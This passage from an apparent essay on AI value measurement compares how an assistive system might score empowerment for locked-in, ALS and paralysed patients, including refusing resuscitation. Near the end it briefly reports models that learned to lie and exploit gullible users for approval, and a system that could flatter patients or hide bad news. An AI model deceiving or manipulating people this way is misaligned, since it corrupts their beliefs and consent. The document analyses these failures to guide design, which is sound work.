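|---|---|---|---|
| Own ratings, added up over time | High score | Depends on how it scores death | Protected only by the dip |
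| Number of options | Score near the bottom | Resuscitates | Protected |
| Possible goals, weighted by what the person seems to want | High score once it learns the goals | Depends on how it scores death | At risk if the weights follow adaptation |
| Inferred preferences | Helps with what he wants | Accepts a clear refusal | Protected if preferences stay fixed |
| A basic minimum and the person's life plans | Helps with his plans | Accepts a considered refusal | Protected by her values before the loss |
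| Options as a floor, own ratings above it | Keeps his abilities, then follows his ratings | Accepts the refusal | Protected unless she consents |

Death is a problem for measures based on ratings as well as those based on options, because people can't rate years they don't live. If the system counts each missing year as 0, it will resuscitate a patient who would rate the rest of his life at 1 out of 10. If it averages only the years he lives, letting an unhappy patient die early improves the score.

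### Weighting the goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way in their conclusion. The robot would start out ignorant of a person's goals, form beliefs about them from experience, and give the likelier ones more weight. If we scale the formula so that equal weights give the original score, it becomes

I = log₂ [ N × Σ p(g) · C(s, g)^ζ ]

N is the number of possible goals, and p(g) is the probability the robot currently assigns to the person having goal g. Suppose there are 1,024 possible goals and a locked-in patient can reliably reach two of them. If the robot considers all the goals equally likely, he scores 1 bit. If it becomes 90% confident that he wants one of those two, his score rises to 9.85 bits. The higher score seems to describe a contented patient much better.

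But the same arithmetic applies to the healthy woman. Disabling her lowers her score from 10 bits to 1, but once she has adapted and the robot has learned her new goals, it rises to 9.85 bits. Making the robot learn more slowly wouldn't help much, because the score is logarithmic. Even if the robot were only 50% confident that she wants one of the two remaining goals, her score would be 9 bits.

The robot could avoid this by planning with today's weights and ignoring how her goals might change. If those weights were equal, it would expect a permanent loss of 9 bits. But if she already cared mostly about music and her children's company, which she could still enjoy if paralysed, today's weights would do little to protect her ability to walk.

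The weighted goals for the patient who refuses resuscitation could include "no resuscitation if my heart stops." This would help only if the robot kept counting that goal after the patient's death instead of giving dead people a score of 0.

### Inferring what the person wants

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the robot and the person share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with several guesses about the reward, watches what the person does, and gives more weight to the guesses that best explain those actions.

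This works well for a refusal of treatment. Suppose the robot starts with a 58% probability that the patient does not want resuscitation, the share who said so in the French survey, and misreads one answer in ten. If the patient signals a refusal, the probability that he means it rises to about 93%. If he signals it again, and the errors are independent, the probability rises to about 99%. There is good reason to ask twice, since a mistake either way would be terrible.

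The robot may learn too little from the contented patient. His behaviour can't reveal a wish for a device he has never heard of, and if he can only signal yes or no, he would need to give at least ten answers to pick out one goal from 1,024. The robot should therefore also tell him what is available.

The healthy woman is safe as long as the robot has learned her preferences and treats them as fixed. But people's preferences change, as Heitzig and Potham object. A robot that assumes they don't could look at her contentment two years after the loss and wrongly infer that she had never cared much about walking. If the designer lets preferences change, the robot again needs a rule about whose rating counts.

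### A minimum, and a life plan

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, draw on the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum. In their model, a person's resources, personal characteristics and society together determine which ways of living are open to that person. An AI system's effect on someone has to pass two tests:

1. The person must still have at least one way of living that meets a minimum for every basic capability, such as bodily health, relationships with others and control over one's surroundings.
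2. For each of the best lives that were open to the person, judged by his or her own considered values, a life at least as good must remain.

A benefit is meaningful only if it improves someone's basic capabilities or the best lives open to them. The option to listen to a thousand more songs, for example, would be a trivial benefit to a patient who doesn't care for music.

The minimum depends on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach the usual level of control over his surroundings. The model therefore does not class every locked-in life as substandard. But a system that paralyses the healthy woman changes her characteristics. On a literal reading, this lowers the minimum she is entitled to, so the system might still pass the first test. A designer could prevent this by always using the minimum that applied before the system acted.

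The second test protects her more reliably, as long as the system uses the values she had before the loss. If it used her adapted values, the second test could also fail to protect her. London and Heidari treat values as fixed and leave changes in them for later work.

Under the model, someone may overrule a competent adult only if the adult is unaware of an important fact, there is no way to tell him in time, the person stepping in knows what he would choose if he were informed, and the interference is proportionate. These conditions don't justify resuscitating a patient who has thought about it carefully and refused. The model is less helpful when the patient refused six years ago and his heart has just stopped, since nobody can then ask whether he has changed his mind.

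London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to automate the model. Automating it would be hard, because the two tests rule out some actions but don't rank the rest.

### A floor that only the person can lower

A simpler combination would have the system try to improve the person's own ratings without reducing what the person is able to do, unless the person consents. Heitzig and Potham's version of this limit has no consent rule, and it may be impossible to satisfy for a patient with ALS, because the disease lowers his capacity whatever the system does. Comparing his capacity with what it would have been without the system solves this, because the system can then always satisfy the limit by doing nothing.

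This floor gives reasonable answers in all three cases. The system can't disable the healthy woman, however well she would adapt. When the other patient's heart stops, he would die without the system, so letting him die takes nothing away from him and the system can accept his refusal. The contented patient keeps everything he can do, and the rest depends on his own ratings.

The rule needs several additions, though. Separate minimums for separate abilities, as in London and Heidari's model, would stop the system from trading the patient's alphabet board for television channels. "Without the system" also stops being a fair comparison once the system runs the patient's eye tracker, because switching the tracker off would then count as doing nothing. The floor should therefore include abilities the patient has come to rely on, but then the rule can become impossible to satisfy again, for example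 when the tracker breaks.

The system could also raise a patient's ratings without changing his options, by flattering him or hiding bad news about his family. The definition of disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* suggests a useful further condition, that the patient has accurate beliefs and acts on his own values. A locked-in patient with a single yes-no signal can still meet this condition, but a system that deceived him would violate it.

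Consent is the weakest part of the proposal. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to lie and to exploit gullible users to get a thumbs-up, and a system that needs consent has a similar incentive. Someone independent of the system should therefore ask for consent before any loss, explain the alternatives, and ask again later if the decision can wait. A person with total locked-in syndrome can't answer, so for them the floor becomes absolute unless they left clear instructions while they still could.
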